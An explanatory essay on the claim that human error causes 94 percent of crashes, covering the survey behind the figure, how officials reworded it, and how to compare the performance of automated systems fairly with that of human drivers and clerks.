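# Human error as an argument for automation, and how to compare AI with people fairly

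## What are the two arguments for replacing people with machines?

Automation means having a machine do a task that a person used to do. One common argument for it is that people get tired, distracted or drunk, their mistakes cause most accidents, and a machine would not make those mistakes. The best-known version is about cars and usually includes a statistic. *Automated Vehicles for Safety*, a web page archived in 2018 from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (the US agency that regulates vehicle safety), called it a "critical and tragic fact" that 94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error. It said automated vehicles could "remove human error from the crash equation".

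The agency dropped the number from its materials in January 2022, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), but the public still sees similar figures. Shapiro (2026), in *Congress’ belated best shot to save American lives and prevent injuries*, wrote for an American trade group that human error causes over 90 percent of collisions, and that autonomous vehicles will therefore cut them dramatically. The UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) gives a British figure of 88 percent. The American number comes from a crash survey that measured something narrower than the cause of each crash.

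Claims like these mix two arguments. The *attribution argument* is that people caused most past failures, so removing people will remove most failures. The *performance argument* is that a machine fails less often than people at the same task under the same conditions, so giving it the task will reduce failures. Both lead to the same recommendation, which is probably why speakers switch between them so easily.

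Shapiro's article makes only the attribution argument. More often, the two arguments appear together. The British press release puts them in adjacent bullet points, one requiring self-driving vehicles to beat the average human driver and the next suggesting that the technology "could cut out human error altogether". The Reason Foundation's *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks* (2026), testimony against a proposed state law, follows a paragraph on the human share of crashes with one on insurance claims against driverless cars. *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (2026), given to a US Senate committee on behalf of the autonomous vehicle industry, likewise moves from "removing human error from the equation" to measured crash rates. Using both arguments isn't dishonest, but they need different evidence, and a listener who accepts the first still needs a reason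 to accept the second.

### An invented town

In an imaginary town, Northam, human drivers cover 10 million miles in a year and have 100 crashes. Investigators study every crash and correctly attribute 94 to a driver's mistake and the other six to ice, burst tyres and a fallen tree.

Northam then replaces all its drivers with machines, which cover the same 10 million miles on the same roads in the same weather. The machines never drink, text or doze, but they misread temporary lane markings at roadworks, brake hard for plastic bags, and pull out in front of motorcycles after misjudging the distance. After a year the town has counted 150 crashes. Six were caused by ice, tyres and trees, as before, and 144 by the machines' mistakes.

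Human error caused 94 percent of Northam's old crashes, and the machines eliminated all of those, but Northam now has 50 percent more crashes than before. The attribution argument fails at the step from "these errors will go" to "most crashes will go", because that step assumes that no new errors take their place. The investigators' record could not have included the new errors, because no machine was driving when they compiled it.

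Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, argues in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* that the human-error claim is a good place to start a discussion of automation but not to end it, partly because automation "shifts some error from driver to designer". *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026), an essay largely in favour of the technology, gives real examples of machine error, including robotaxis that passed stopped school buses and others that drove into closed construction zones on freeways. We need measurements to know how often such errors happen compared with human lapses.

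The second weakness is in the 94 percent figure itself. Vice's *Famous statistic blaming car crashes on human error is wrong* points out that because people are driving, the last action before a crash is probably a person's. A high human share therefore follows largely from who is at the wheel, however well or badly they drive. The same article calls the statistic "made up", which goes too far. The number came from real crash data, which the agency's own web page and many others then misdescribed.

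Drivers in the neighbouring town of Southam also have 100 crashes in a year, and investigators there also blame a driver for 94 of them. But Southam's drivers cover 100 million miles in that year, so they are ten times as safe per mile as Northam's, even though the human share of crashes is the same in both towns.

| | Miles driven | Crashes | Put down to a human driver | Crashes per million miles |
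|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northam, human drivers | 10 million | 100 | 94 (94%) | 10 |
| Northam, machines | 10 million | 150 | 0 (0%) | 15 |
| Southam, human drivers | 100 million | 100 | 94 (94%) | 1 |

Before computers played chess, for example, people made 100 percent of the blunders. Nobody could have predicted from that percentage how well the first chess programs would play, and they played badly.

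The attribution argument for automation can also be weak where the performance argument is strong. For example, an icy bridge might account for 80 of 100 crashes in a third town, and drivers' mistakes for only 20. The attribution argument would seem weak there, but a machine that detects ice early and slows down might halve the crashes, so the town should want it for its performance.

A defender of the attribution argument could reply that Northam's machines are absurdly bad and that no company would put them on the road. That may be true, but a company learns that its machines are good enough by measuring how they drive, and someone who appeals to those measurements is now making the performance argument.

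The attribution argument still supports a more modest but useful claim, that machines might do better than people because they are not prone to some human failures. In a speech that appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*, Senator Ted Cruz correctly observed in February 2026 that autonomous vehicles do not drive drunk or text at the wheel. Such differences suggest where to look for improvement. But machines can also make other human errors, such as misjudging a gap in traffic or failing to notice a cyclist, so the share of crashes attributed to human error cannot simply be treated as the share that automation would prevent.

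### What a comparison needs

*Error attribution* means deciding which person, machine or condition to name as the source of a failure. This is hard when a failure has several causes. Suppose a driver on worn tyres crashes after taking an icy bend slightly too fast, on a road that the council forgot to salt. All four factors contributed, but an investigator whose form has room for only one answer has to choose between them.

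The popular claims are worded differently and mean different things. Shapiro wrote that human error "causes" crashes. The British government described drivers as "contributing to" them. Marketing copy from Waymo, the robotaxi company, said that 94 percent of crashes "involve" human error, as APM Research Lab reported. Fulton (2026) testified to a House of Representatives committee that human error was the "final critical factor" in over 90 percent of crashes, but not the only reason for them. If drivers contribute to 88 percent of collisions, bad roads may contribute to half of those same collisions, since contributions overlap and need not add up to 100 percent.

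The performance argument requires only a count of failures, whoever was to blame, and the *exposure*, which is the amount of activity in which a failure could have happened. For cars, that is usually miles driven. Dividing the failures by the exposure gives a *rate*. Defant cites official figures of 39,254 traffic deaths in the United States in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles, which implies an exposure of about 3.3 trillion miles. The raw count cannot show whether American driving is safe, because a country with a tenth of the deaths and a hundredth of the miles would have ten times the death rate.

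A rate for the machine is of little use without a *baseline*, the human performance to compare it with. "The human driver is the control group," Defant writes. That leaves open which human driver to use. The British government's standard is the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. A machine could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

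Exposure and baseline also have to match in kind. A mile of empty motorway offers fewer chances to hit someone than a mile past a school as pupils are leaving, and a fleet that stays off the road in snow avoids some of the most dangerous miles. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, dealt with part of this by comparing crash involvements per million miles for robotaxis and human drivers in the same areas and years. They also had to judge which robotaxi incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police, because the human figures included only reported crashes.

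A low crash rate can also be luck. Suppose a driverless fleet enters the original Northam, where people have 10 crashes per million miles, and has 5 crashes in its first million miles. Its rate is half the human one, but crashes are rare and irregular, and a fleet no better than people would sometimes do that well by chance. A *confidence interval* is a range of values for the true rate that accounts for this chance variation. The most common kind is the 95 percent interval. If many researchers each collected new data and calculated the range in the same way, about 95 in 100 of their ranges would contain the true rate. For 5 crashes in a million miles, a standard calculation gives a range of roughly 1.6 to 11.7 per million. The human rate of 10 is inside that range, so the data do not yet show that the machines are better.

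More miles narrow the interval. If the fleet reaches 10 million miles with 50 crashes, its rate is still 5 per million, but the interval shrinks to about 3.7 to 6.6, well below the human rate of 10. A short perfect record is weak evidence. With no crashes in 100,000 miles, the interval runs from zero to about 37 per million, more than three times the human rate. Deaths are rarer still. At the American rate of 1.19 per 100 million miles, a fleet exactly as deadly as the average human driver would have about a 30% chance of completing its first 100 million miles without a death.

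Waymo publishes its safety figures in this form, as crashes per million miles beside a human benchmark, with 95 percent confidence intervals on the charts. The intervals account only for random variation. If one side's record leaves out minor crashes, or the two sides drove on different kinds of road, neither the intervals nor more miles of data will correct the comparison.

### Who is still in the loop

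People use "self-driving" for two arrangements that should be considered separately. In *driver assistance*, the car steers, brakes or does both, and a human must supervise it. In *driverless operation*, no human driver is in the vehicle.

Engineers use a finer scale with six levels, which NHTSA describes. At level 0 the human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. A level 1 system can help with either steering or speed, and a level 2 system can control both at once, but the human must keep watching the road. At level 3 the system does all the driving in some circumstances, and the human must be ready to take over when the system signals. A level 4 system needs no human attention within its limits, such as a mapped part of a city, and a level 5 system would have no such limits. Robotaxis that carry passengers with an empty driver's seat are at level 4. *Advanced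 Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, lists a recurring problem at level 2, where people stop paying attention to a car that seems to be driving well.

Driver assistance does not remove the person, so the attribution argument does not apply to it, even if the argument is sound. The crash rate of supervised cars reflects both the system and the human who catches, or fails to catch, its mistakes, so it cannot show how the system would do alone. Farrah told the senators that driver assistance "is not autonomous driving". At the same hearing Cruz, arguing for autonomous vehicles, pointed to insurers that charge less for cars in "full self-driving mode". But according to NHTSA, every car on sale in the United States needs its driver's full attention.

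Driverless cars rely on people too. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, Smith (2026) objected to the word "driverless" because these vehicles do have drivers, namely the companies that develop and deploy them, working through software and human staff. Some of those staff are remote assistants, who help a car from a distance. So when a driverless fleet does well, that is evidence about the whole operation, including the assistants.

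The same two arguments apply to office work, where the machine is often an *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. If a firm's clerks process every invoice, they will have made nearly all its invoice errors, just as drivers are present in nearly all crashes. A manager who replaces the clerks for that reason is repeating Northam's mistake. The manager needs to know how many errors the clerks and the agent each make per thousand invoices, on a similar mix of easy and difficult ones. Supervision also matters here, as it does on the road. If a clerk approves each payment an agent prepares, a low error rate may be largely due to the clerk, and it could rise once the agent pays bills unchecked.

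## What did the survey behind the 94 percent figure measure?

The 94 percent figure comes from the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, for which NHTSA sent researchers to crash scenes around the United States from 2005 to 2007. Congress authorised the survey in a 2005 transport law. Carmakers were then introducing electronic stability control, lane-departure warnings and other crash-prevention aids, but engineers lacked national data on what happened just before a crash. NHTSA told Congress in *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) that the last comparable study was nearly 30 years old and came from a small area in Indiana.

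This purpose explains much about the data. Someone designing a warning system wants to know what drivers were failing to do when a warning might have helped, and the survey's method suits that question well. It is much less suited to determining what causes crashes, despite the word "causation" in the title.

### Which crashes the researchers investigated

NHTSA chose its crashes in four stages. It started with 24 areas it already used for another crash database. Within each area it picked blocks of hours and then days of the week, with higher odds for times that had more crashes the year before. A researcher on duty during one of those times listened to police and ambulance radio and drove to every crash until one met the survey's conditions.

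The survey included a crash only if it happened on a road between 6 a.m. and midnight and an ambulance was sent. At least one of the first three vehicles involved had to be a car, SUV, van or light truck damaged badly enough to need towing. The police and at least one of those three vehicles had to still be at the scene when the researcher arrived, and the police had to complete a report.

These rules exclude most minor collisions, as well as crashes in the small hours, when drunk drivers make up more of the traffic. The older Indiana study had a similar problem. According to its report, *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (Treat, Tumbas and colleagues, 1979), the study's teams saw too few night-time and drink-related accidents during the period when they worked only from late morning to late evening.

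Crashes that brought an ambulance and a tow truck did not always leave someone badly hurt. The *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey Data Book* (Singh, 2008) reports that, after weighting, police recorded no injury in 21 percent of the crashes and only a possible injury in another 31 percent. Someone died in about 2 percent. NHTSA later used the phrase "serious crashes" on its website, which fits this sample rather loosely.

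The researchers hurried to the scene because tow trucks take cars away, memories fade, and people who have gone home may, as NHTSA put it, "rethink the events and possibly alter them". They therefore began by interviewing drivers, passengers and witnesses on the spot, or someone who could answer for a driver too badly hurt to talk. They asked about the trip, the driver's mood, tiredness and experience, the vehicle and the road. They also took photographs, drew diagrams and, where they could, downloaded data from the car's event recorder. The database has fields for at least 600 items of information about each crash.

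The survey covered about 6,950 crashes. NHTSA left 1,479 of them out of its national estimates, either because they came from the first six months, when the survey was starting up, or because they did not meet the survey's conditions for inclusion. It gave each of the remaining 5,470 or so a weight equal to one divided by the probability of selecting that crash, so a crash with a 1 in 400 chance of selection stands for 400 crashes. The weighted cases represent about 2,189,000 crashes nationwide over two and a half years, which makes the average weight almost exactly 400.

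The weights vary widely, though. In Singh's tables of vehicle damage, one of the 24 areas accounts for less than 4 percent of the records but almost 22 percent of the weighted total, so the judgement of the researchers there could noticeably affect a national percentage.

### How a crash got its critical reason

NHTSA coded the crashes using an approach that K. Perchonok of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory set out in 1972. It treats a crash as a simplified chain of events leading up to the first injury or damage.

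Suppose a tired driver on a wet, narrow road looks down at a ringing phone, drifts over the centre line and hits a van. The researcher first records what the car was doing beforehand, which was going straight. The researcher then records crossing the line as the *critical event*, the event that put the car on a course where reasonable driving could no longer prevent the collision. Distraction by the phone is the *critical reason*, meaning the immediate reason for the critical event and often the last failure in the chain. The researcher lists the tiredness, the wet surface and the narrow road as *associated factors*, which are conditions that were present, whether or not they contributed.

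The researchers could list any number of associated factors for each of the first three vehicles in a crash. But they normally chose only one critical reason for the whole crash, and assigned it to a driver, a vehicle or the environment, which covers the road and the weather. NHTSA acknowledged that a critical reason chosen this way "can be subjective in nature".

The chain was useful to engineers because it gave them some idea of how many crashes an intersection warning or stability control might address. In 36 percent of the crashes, the vehicle with the critical reason was turning or crossing at an intersection, and in 22 percent it ran off the edge of the road.

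Using the chain to divide responsibility, however, gives recent failures more weight than old ones. A tyre wears down over months, and a highway department may have built a dangerous bend decades ago, but the driver keeps steering and braking until the last second.

### The 94 percent and what is in it

The 2008 report gives no overall percentage for drivers. Smith thought the omission was probably intentional, but the report's totals give a figure of 93 percent, which NHTSA officials often quoted. The 94 percent figure appeared in NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), a two-page summary by Santokh Singh, the statistician who had compiled the data book.

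| Critical reason assigned to | Estimated crashes | Share of crashes | Margin (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 2,046,000 | 94% | ±2.2 points |
| Vehicles | 44,000 | 2% | ±0.7 |
| Environment | 52,000 | 2% | ±1.3 |
| Unknown | 47,000 | 2% | ±1.4 |

The counts in the first column put the drivers' share just under 93.5 percent, which would normally round to 93. The difference hardly matters, since the confidence interval runs from about 92 to 96 percent. But that interval covers only sampling error. If NHTSA had told its researchers to pick the earliest failure in each chain of events, or to name every failure that contributed, the results could have changed by far more than two points.

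Singh also divided the crashes assigned to drivers by type of error. The percentages are shares of those crashes, and the examples come from both reports.

| Type of driver error | Share | Margin | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% | ±2.2 points | failing to look properly, distraction, daydreaming |
| Decision | 33% | ±3.7 | going too fast for a curve, misjudging a gap |
| Performance | 11% | ±2.7 | overcorrecting, poor steering |
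| Non-performance | 7% | ±1.0 | falling asleep, having a heart attack |
| Other | 8% | ±1.9 | |

The largest item in the 2008 breakdown, at about 20 percent, is "inadequate surveillance", which means the driver did not look when it mattered, or looked but did not see.

The term "human error" fits some of this list poorly. The 2008 report attributes an estimated 49,000 crashes to drivers who had a heart attack or another physical impairment, more than the 45,000 it attributes to vehicle defects of every kind. A machine would not have heart attacks, but few people would call one a mistake. The breakdown also has no category for alcohol. The researchers recorded blood alcohol, but a critical reason describes what went wrong just before the crash, so a drunk driver who ran off a bend would probably appear under speed or steering.

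### Worn tyres, glare and a hidden stop sign

NHTSA published several of its cases to show how the coding worked, and they make it easier to see what the 94 percent contains.

The 94 percent attributed to drivers includes a crash that NHTSA chose to illustrate *vehicle deficiency*. A woman in a pickup truck tried to overtake a minivan in the rain, on a curving urban highway, just as the road narrowed and began to climb. When she changed down and accelerated, the back of the truck slipped and she lost control. The truck spun across the minivan's path, hit the concrete barrier and bounced back into the minivan. The truck's two rear tyres had 1/32 inch of tread left, less than a millimetre. The researcher listed the tyres, the rain and the wet road as associated factors, but the critical reason was a driver's decision error, "too fast for conditions".

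The coding is defensible, because she would probably have kept control if she had slowed down. But good tyres would probably also have let her keep control at the same speed, so a garage could have prevented the crash by replacing hers the week before.

In another case, a woman turned left at a junction in the dark and hit an oncoming car. She thought she had time, but headlight glare from other traffic had obscured her view of the car. Researchers recorded her misjudgement of the gap as the critical reason and glare as an associated factor. Yet in 24 other crashes they named glare itself as the critical reason, and counted those crashes under the environment. Whatever the differences between the cases, deciding whether to attribute a crash to the driver or to the glare must have required judgement.

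A third driver, aged 22, rolled an SUV on a curve in steady rain. She had just picked up her runaway brother from the police, after spending 14 of the previous 24 hours in an airport or on a plane, and was unfamiliar with both the vehicle and the road. The researcher recorded nine associated factors, including fatigue, distraction, the wet road and her emotional state. The critical reason was again driving too fast for the conditions. That reason omits most of what someone trying to prevent similar crashes would want to know, although the case file contains all of it.

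In one crash, researchers gave the critical reason as a stop sign completely covered by leaves and branches. A 63-year-old woman on an unfamiliar route home looked for a sign or signal at the junction, saw none and drove into the side of a crossing SUV. She had also been thinking about an appointment that evening, and the researcher noted inattention as an associated factor. Researchers named signs or signals as the critical reason in only five crashes in the weighted sample.

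Another driver turned left across a junction when a truck was hiding an oncoming car. Her critical reason was that she "turned with obstructed view", a decision error. Treating the two women differently makes some sense, because a driver who can see that a truck is in the way can wait, whereas nobody can obey a sign she has no way of noticing. But if that was the principle, the survey attributed a crash to the environment only when the driver had almost no chance of avoiding it, and to the driver whenever better driving might have prevented it.

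The raw counts in the 2008 report suggest how often conditions other than the driver's behaviour were present without becoming the critical reason.

| Condition | Vehicles with it as an associated factor | Crashes with it as the critical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wet or slick road | 1,148 | 58 |
| Tyre or wheel problem | 526 | 56 |
| View blocked by road design, an object or another vehicle | 265 | 19 |
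| Brake problem | 66 | 39 |

Dividing one column by the other does not give a percentage, because one counts vehicles and the other counts crashes. Two cars that collide on a wet road appear twice in the first column. Many of those wet roads and worn tyres may also have made no difference. People drive on wet roads every day without crashing, and the survey has no comparison group of drivers who did not crash. The contrast between brakes and wet roads is still striking. A driver whose brakes fail has little opportunity to make a later mistake, but someone can always say that a driver on a wet road was going too fast.

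### Neither cause nor fault

NHTSA disclosed the limits of the figure. The 2008 report warns at least five times that the critical reason is not, or may not be, the cause of the crash, and two of those warnings add that it does not assign fault. In the 2015 summary, Singh repeated the warning in italics and added that, in the 94 percent of crashes where the critical reason was assigned to the driver, the assignment was not "intended to blame the driver for causing the crash". Several NHTSA officials told Smith that they deliberately avoided mentioning causation when discussing these numbers.

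The warning was easy to miss, though, because it comes after the opening paragraph of the 2015 summary. In that paragraph, Singh gave the 94 percent figure and described the critical reason as "the last event in the crash causal chain". A hurried reader would see 94 percent assigned to drivers and the word "causal", and might well stop before reaching the warning.

Singh's other warning, which has had much less attention, was that the 2 percent figure for vehicles might not represent the part played by faults inside the car. The researchers looked at the vehicles only from the outside, at the roadside, so the problems they found were mostly visible ones, such as bad tyres. If a hidden steering fault sent a car off the road, the researcher could easily have attributed the crash to the driver's steering.

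One Maine resident used NHTSA's summary to argue against vehicle inspections in testimony to state legislators. He wrote that drivers cause 94 percent of accidents and mechanical failure only 2 percent, but the survey's researchers had not properly inspected the vehicles.

### The Indiana study

The other common source for the claim that people cause nine crashes in ten is the study that NHTSA had described to Congress as out of date. Treat and colleagues at Indiana University, also working for NHTSA, investigated accidents in Monroe County in the first half of the 1970s. They called the study "tri-level" because it had three levels of detail. They collected police and licensing records for the county, sent technicians to 2,258 accident scenes, and had a team of specialists re-examine 420 accidents in depth. A psychologist or sociologist interviewed the drivers again, an automotive engineer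 inspected the cars in a garage, and the specialists then met to agree on what had caused each accident.

The investigators did set out to find causes, which they defined as deficiencies without which the accident would not have occurred. One accident could have several causes. They also graded their confidence, with "certain" meant to be comparable to 95 percent confidence and "probable" to 80 percent. The results of the in-depth investigations appear below beside those of the later survey.

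| | Indiana study, certain cause | Indiana study, certain or probable cause | 2005–2007 survey, critical reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.7% | 92.6% | 94% |
| Environment | 12.4% | 33.8% | 2% |
| Vehicle | 4.5% | 12.6% | 2% |

The Indiana team could name both the driver and the road as causes of the same accident, which is why the middle column adds up to 139 percent. The later researchers normally had to choose one, so the 92.6 and 94 percent figures are not directly comparable. The difference in method probably explains much of the fall in the environment's share from a third of accidents to a fiftieth, so the fall doesn't show that roads became 17 times less important. *Human Error in Road Accidents*, an article by the human factors writer Green, cites the Indiana finding that human error was the sole cause in 57 percent of accidents. In more than a third, then, a human cause combined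 with something wrong in the vehicle or the environment.

The Indiana results also suggest that closer inspection finds more vehicle faults. Technicians at the scene named a vehicle problem as at least a probable cause in 9.1 percent of accidents, compared with 12.6 percent for the team with the garage. A 2006 federal study of large trucks, cited by Hauer (2019) in *Crash Causation Studies*, assigned 10 percent of its critical reasons to vehicles. These figures make the later survey's 2 percent look low, but nobody can calculate from them how many defects it missed, because trucks differ from cars and cars changed between the early 1970s and 2005.

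Even when a crash can have several causes, the human share depends on what counts as a deficiency. Treat and colleagues compared each driver with an alert, sober person "employing good defensive driving practices", and each car with the standard its maker had built it to. They called the choice of standards "somewhat arbitrary" and noted that they would have listed many more vehicle causes if they had assumed that a normal car has radar-operated brakes. Under that assumption, if an inattentive driver ran into a stationary car, the investigators would record a vehicle deficiency that they would not have recorded under the original standard.

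Hauer, a road-safety researcher, goes further and argues that the definition of a cause made the result inevitable. He says almost every crash was bound to be classified as human-caused, while factors that affected a crash without meeting the definition were not counted. "Inevitable" may be a little strong for the 70.7 percent figure, which included only causes the investigators were certain of. It seems about right for the 92.6 percent figure, since a driver who always drives defensively will avoid most crashes almost by definition.

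Treat and colleagues also acknowledged the problem of hindsight. Investigators know that the accident happened, and psychological experiments had found that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. Treat and colleagues concluded that removing a factor blamed for a certain percentage of accidents would not necessarily eliminate that percentage. They also warned that preventing accidents with human causes need not mean changing how people behave. For a driver who fails to notice traffic slowing ahead, they suggested better brake lights or automatic braking.

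David Shinar, who co-wrote the study, later complained that people often cited it "for the wrong reason". He said it had identified behaviour that, if different, would have prevented the accident, but "never purported to say that these are the cause of the accidents". His remarks circulate mostly second-hand, through *Accident Statistics on Driver Error*, in which Green traces them to a question-and-answer session after a conference paper by Rumar, published in 1985. Green also quotes a related complaint that Rumar made a few years earlier, that researchers use human factors "as a scrap box" for every accident in which they find no technical error.

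Shinar's remark should be read carefully, because the 1979 report does call these things causes, including in its title. Treat and colleagues stated their criterion explicitly, although Green finds it unclear. Under that criterion, the driver's behaviour was a cause, possibly one of several, and Shinar was objecting to readers who had treated it as the only cause.

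## How did the figure become an argument for self-driving cars?

NHTSA officials were quoting a version of the figure before the agency published one. Smith recorded in 2013 that they usually said human error is "the critical reason for 93% of crashes". They kept the survey's term, "critical reason", but Smith noticed that the claim holds only if "human error" means the same as "driver error", and pedestrians and road engineers make errors too.

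The idea was also older than the survey. Smith listed a British study from 1980 that found driver error, pedestrian error or impairment to be the main contributory factor in 95 percent of crashes. An American study from 2001 found that drivers' behaviour caused or contributed to 99 percent of crashes. So Singh's 2015 summary gave an official figure for something many people already believed, which probably helped the figure spread.

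Singh wrote that the critical reason "was assigned to the driver in 94 percent" of crashes. Officials later added the phrase "human error", the focus on serious or fatal crashes, and the connection to automated vehicles, none of which appeared in the two pages that NHTSA published.

### How the wording changed

Mark Rosekind, who ran NHTSA in 2016, did much to connect the number with self-driving cars. *The 94% number* (Kilcarr, 2016), a report from that January's Washington Auto Show, quotes him calling a "human mistake" the "critical factor" in 94 percent of fatal crashes. The survey does not support the word "fatal", because Singh's percentage covers all the crashes in the survey, and only about 2 percent of those were fatal.

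In April, Rosekind (2016) stayed much closer to the original, calling "a human error or decision" the critical reason in 94 percent of crashes. He said this while introducing the subject of road behaviour, in a speech that also covered vehicle standards, recalls and the car industry's attitude to safety.

By July Rosekind was basing a prediction on the number. In a speech to a symposium on automated vehicles, which appears in NHTSA's *Remarks* (2016), he said that 94 percent of crashes "can be tied back to a human choice or error", and that if there were a way to account for all those choices, we could "potentially prevent or mitigate 19 of every 20 crashes", or 95 percent. He was using the share of crashes attributed to people, almost unchanged, as the share that technology might prevent or mitigate, although the survey's researchers had not tested any technology.

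Later in the same speech, he said that automated vehicles would have to be safer than human drivers. He asked whether they should be two, five or ten times safer, and challenged his audience to work out how to measure it.

NHTSA made the boldest version of the claim on its consumer website. In October 2016, the site's *Safety Technology* page described new technologies as "capable of eliminating 94 percent of fatal crashes involving human error". Taken literally, that is a claim about how well the devices work, and the ones NHTSA recommended on the page included lane departure warnings and reversing cameras. Measured effects are much smaller. Chase (2022), in *The Road Ahead for Automated Vehicles*, told a House subcommittee that, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, lane departure warning can reduce single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on injury crashes by over 20 percent,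 which is a good result for a device that only warns the driver.

In November 2016 Rosekind told senators that the figure represented "the untold potential of automated vehicle technologies". In the same testimony, published by the U.S. Department of Transportation, he said that fully self-driving cars might eliminate all traffic deaths. Preventing every crash counted in the 94 percent would not achieve that.

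Elaine Chao, who became Transportation Secretary in 2017, used the figure to argue for self-driving cars. In *Building a Safer Future*, Chao (2017) told car dealers that research showed 94 percent of serious crashes were due to human error, and concluded, "So Autonomous Vehicle Systems are the next frontier in safety." This argument leaves out how well the systems drive.

The following March, Chao (2018), in *AV 3.0 Summit Event*, called human error "the root cause" of highway deaths and injuries, and in the next sentence "a factor in 94% of all highway accidents". The second claim is fairly modest, but the first is close to the opposite of what the survey recorded. The survey recorded critical reasons, and a critical reason is often the last failure in a chain of events, whereas a root cause is at the start.

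NHTSA also made an economic argument on its automated vehicles page, the one with the "critical and tragic fact". It put the cost of crashes in 2010 at $242 billion in economic activity and another $594 billion in lost lives and reduced quality of life. NHTSA wrote that eliminating the vast majority of crashes "could erase these costs".

| Date | Who | Which crashes | How the wording connected them to people |
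|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Singh, for NHTSA | crashes in the survey | critical reason "assigned to the driver" |
| January 2016 | Rosekind, reported by Kilcarr | fatal crashes | a "human mistake" is the "critical factor" |
| April 2016 | Rosekind | crashes | human error or decision is "the critical reason" |
| July 2016 | Rosekind, for NHTSA | crashes | "tied back to a human choice or error" |
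| September 2017 | Chao | serious crashes | "due to human error" |
| March 2018 | Chao | all highway accidents | human error is "a factor" |
| December 2018 | NHTSA web page | serious crashes | "due to human error" |

Rosekind's April version was more accurate than his January one, and Chao used a careful phrase right after a careless one, so the wording did not get steadily worse. This looks more like people using a convenient statistic than a plan to distort it.

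### The campaign to drop the number

State agencies repeated the looser versions, and Streetsblog USA's October 2020 article *The 94% Error* lists several examples. The national association of state transport departments had called human error "the cause of 94 percent of all serious crashes" in a video. Ohio's office for new vehicle technology had said in its annual report that adding automated vehicles would remove human error as a cause of crashes. When the writer challenged this, a spokesman for the Ohio transport department replied with links showing that NHTSA had made the same claim.

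Steve Gent, Iowa's head of traffic safety, defended the number as "generalizing the results from this study" to give the best estimate of what causes crashes. But Singh had warned readers not to treat a critical reason as the cause of an individual crash, and the same warning applies to a total of critical reasons from thousands of crashes.

In December 2021 a group of safety organisations, including the Consumer Federation of America, wrote to Pete Buttigieg, Chao's successor. They said the figure "ignores the complexities of crashes", according to an Associated Press story carried by Sentinel Colorado. They also wanted the department to issue overdue vehicle standards and supervise autonomous vehicles more closely.

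The most prominent critic was Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, the board that investigates transport accidents. In October 2021 she tweeted "Stop with the 94%!", as Vice reported. In January 2022 she told the Associated Press that NHTSA's continued use of the number was "dangerous" and that the department should stop. NHTSA replied that it would soon update its website "to address that characterization of the data", and it removed the figure within days.

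Even the news story that prompted the correction got the claim slightly wrong. Its opening said the statistic showed that 94 percent of serious crashes are "solely due to driver error", but the NHTSA sentence it quoted later did not contain the word "solely".

When a Streetsblog interviewer asked Homendy for the true percentage, she said that some of it was road users' decisions, "but it ain't 94 percent". She was right that the survey had not shown that people cause 94 percent of crashes, but that does not mean the real share is lower. The Indiana results had already shown how much such a share depends on the rules for naming a cause, and Homendy did not propose a different rule or number.

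### What Homendy wanted instead

Homendy objected mainly that the number conflicted with the *Safe System approach*, which the NTSB had been urging on the government. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Roadway Safety Strategy* (2026) explains that people will make mistakes, so designers and managers should keep the risk of mistakes low and make sure that the crashes they do lead to don't kill or seriously injure anybody. The approach relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may still work.

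An invented crash in Streetsblog USA's article shows the difference. A driver is doing 40 miles per hour in a 30 zone, on a road that engineers built to be forgiving at 40. The driver has recently swapped a small car for a tall pickup. At a badly lit junction with wide, sweeping corners, the driver turns on a green light without slowing much and kills a pedestrian crossing with the walk signal. The critical reason would be the driver's failure to give way. The article concedes that tighter corners, better lighting and a lower bonnet might not have prevented that failure, but they could have made the collision survivable.

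A critical reason explains how a crash began, but the Safe System approach focuses mainly on deaths and serious injuries, which also depend on what happens afterwards. According to the department's strategy, about 40 percent of people who die of crash injuries are alive when first responders arrive. In rural areas, 39 percent of fatal crash victims take one to two hours to reach a hospital, compared with 10 percent in towns and cities. The 2005–2007 survey could not have found that problem, because the chain of events it recorded for each crash ended at the first injury or damage.

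The strategy also reports that more than half of American road deaths happen at night, although only a quarter of travel does, which works out to at least three times as many deaths per mile as in daylight. Rural roads have 41 percent of the deaths and 31 percent of the miles, so their death rate per mile is about one and a half times the urban rate. These gaps do not prove that the roads are at fault, because drunk and tired drivers are more common at night and rural traffic is often faster. But a highway department can install lights or a barrier without first deciding how much of the problem is due to drivers.

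Homendy thought the 94 percent figure discouraged that kind of work. She told Streetsblog that repeating it was "almost letting everybody else off the hook", meaning planners, designers, engineers and regulators. She also complained that after NHTSA put the number on its automated-vehicle page, people in that industry used it to say their cars would simply fix the problem.

In her February 2022 *Remarks before the General Aviation Manufacturers Association*, Homendy gave another example, the 2018 crash in which an automated Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road. The operator was watching a show on her phone, so Uber might have blamed the crash on human error alone. But NTSB investigators found that Uber had also disabled the car's automatic emergency braking, and that nobody had programmed the system to expect pedestrians crossing where the woman did.

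It is hard to say how much harm the statistic did. Homendy did not point to a road improvement or vehicle rule that officials had abandoned because of it. Rosekind, who probably did as much as anyone to popularise the number, was also pursuing recalls and new vehicle standards. He ended his July 2016 speech with an NHTSA estimate that car safety technologies had saved 613,501 lives in 50 years. Those technologies include seat belts and air bags, which protect people after a driver has made a mistake.

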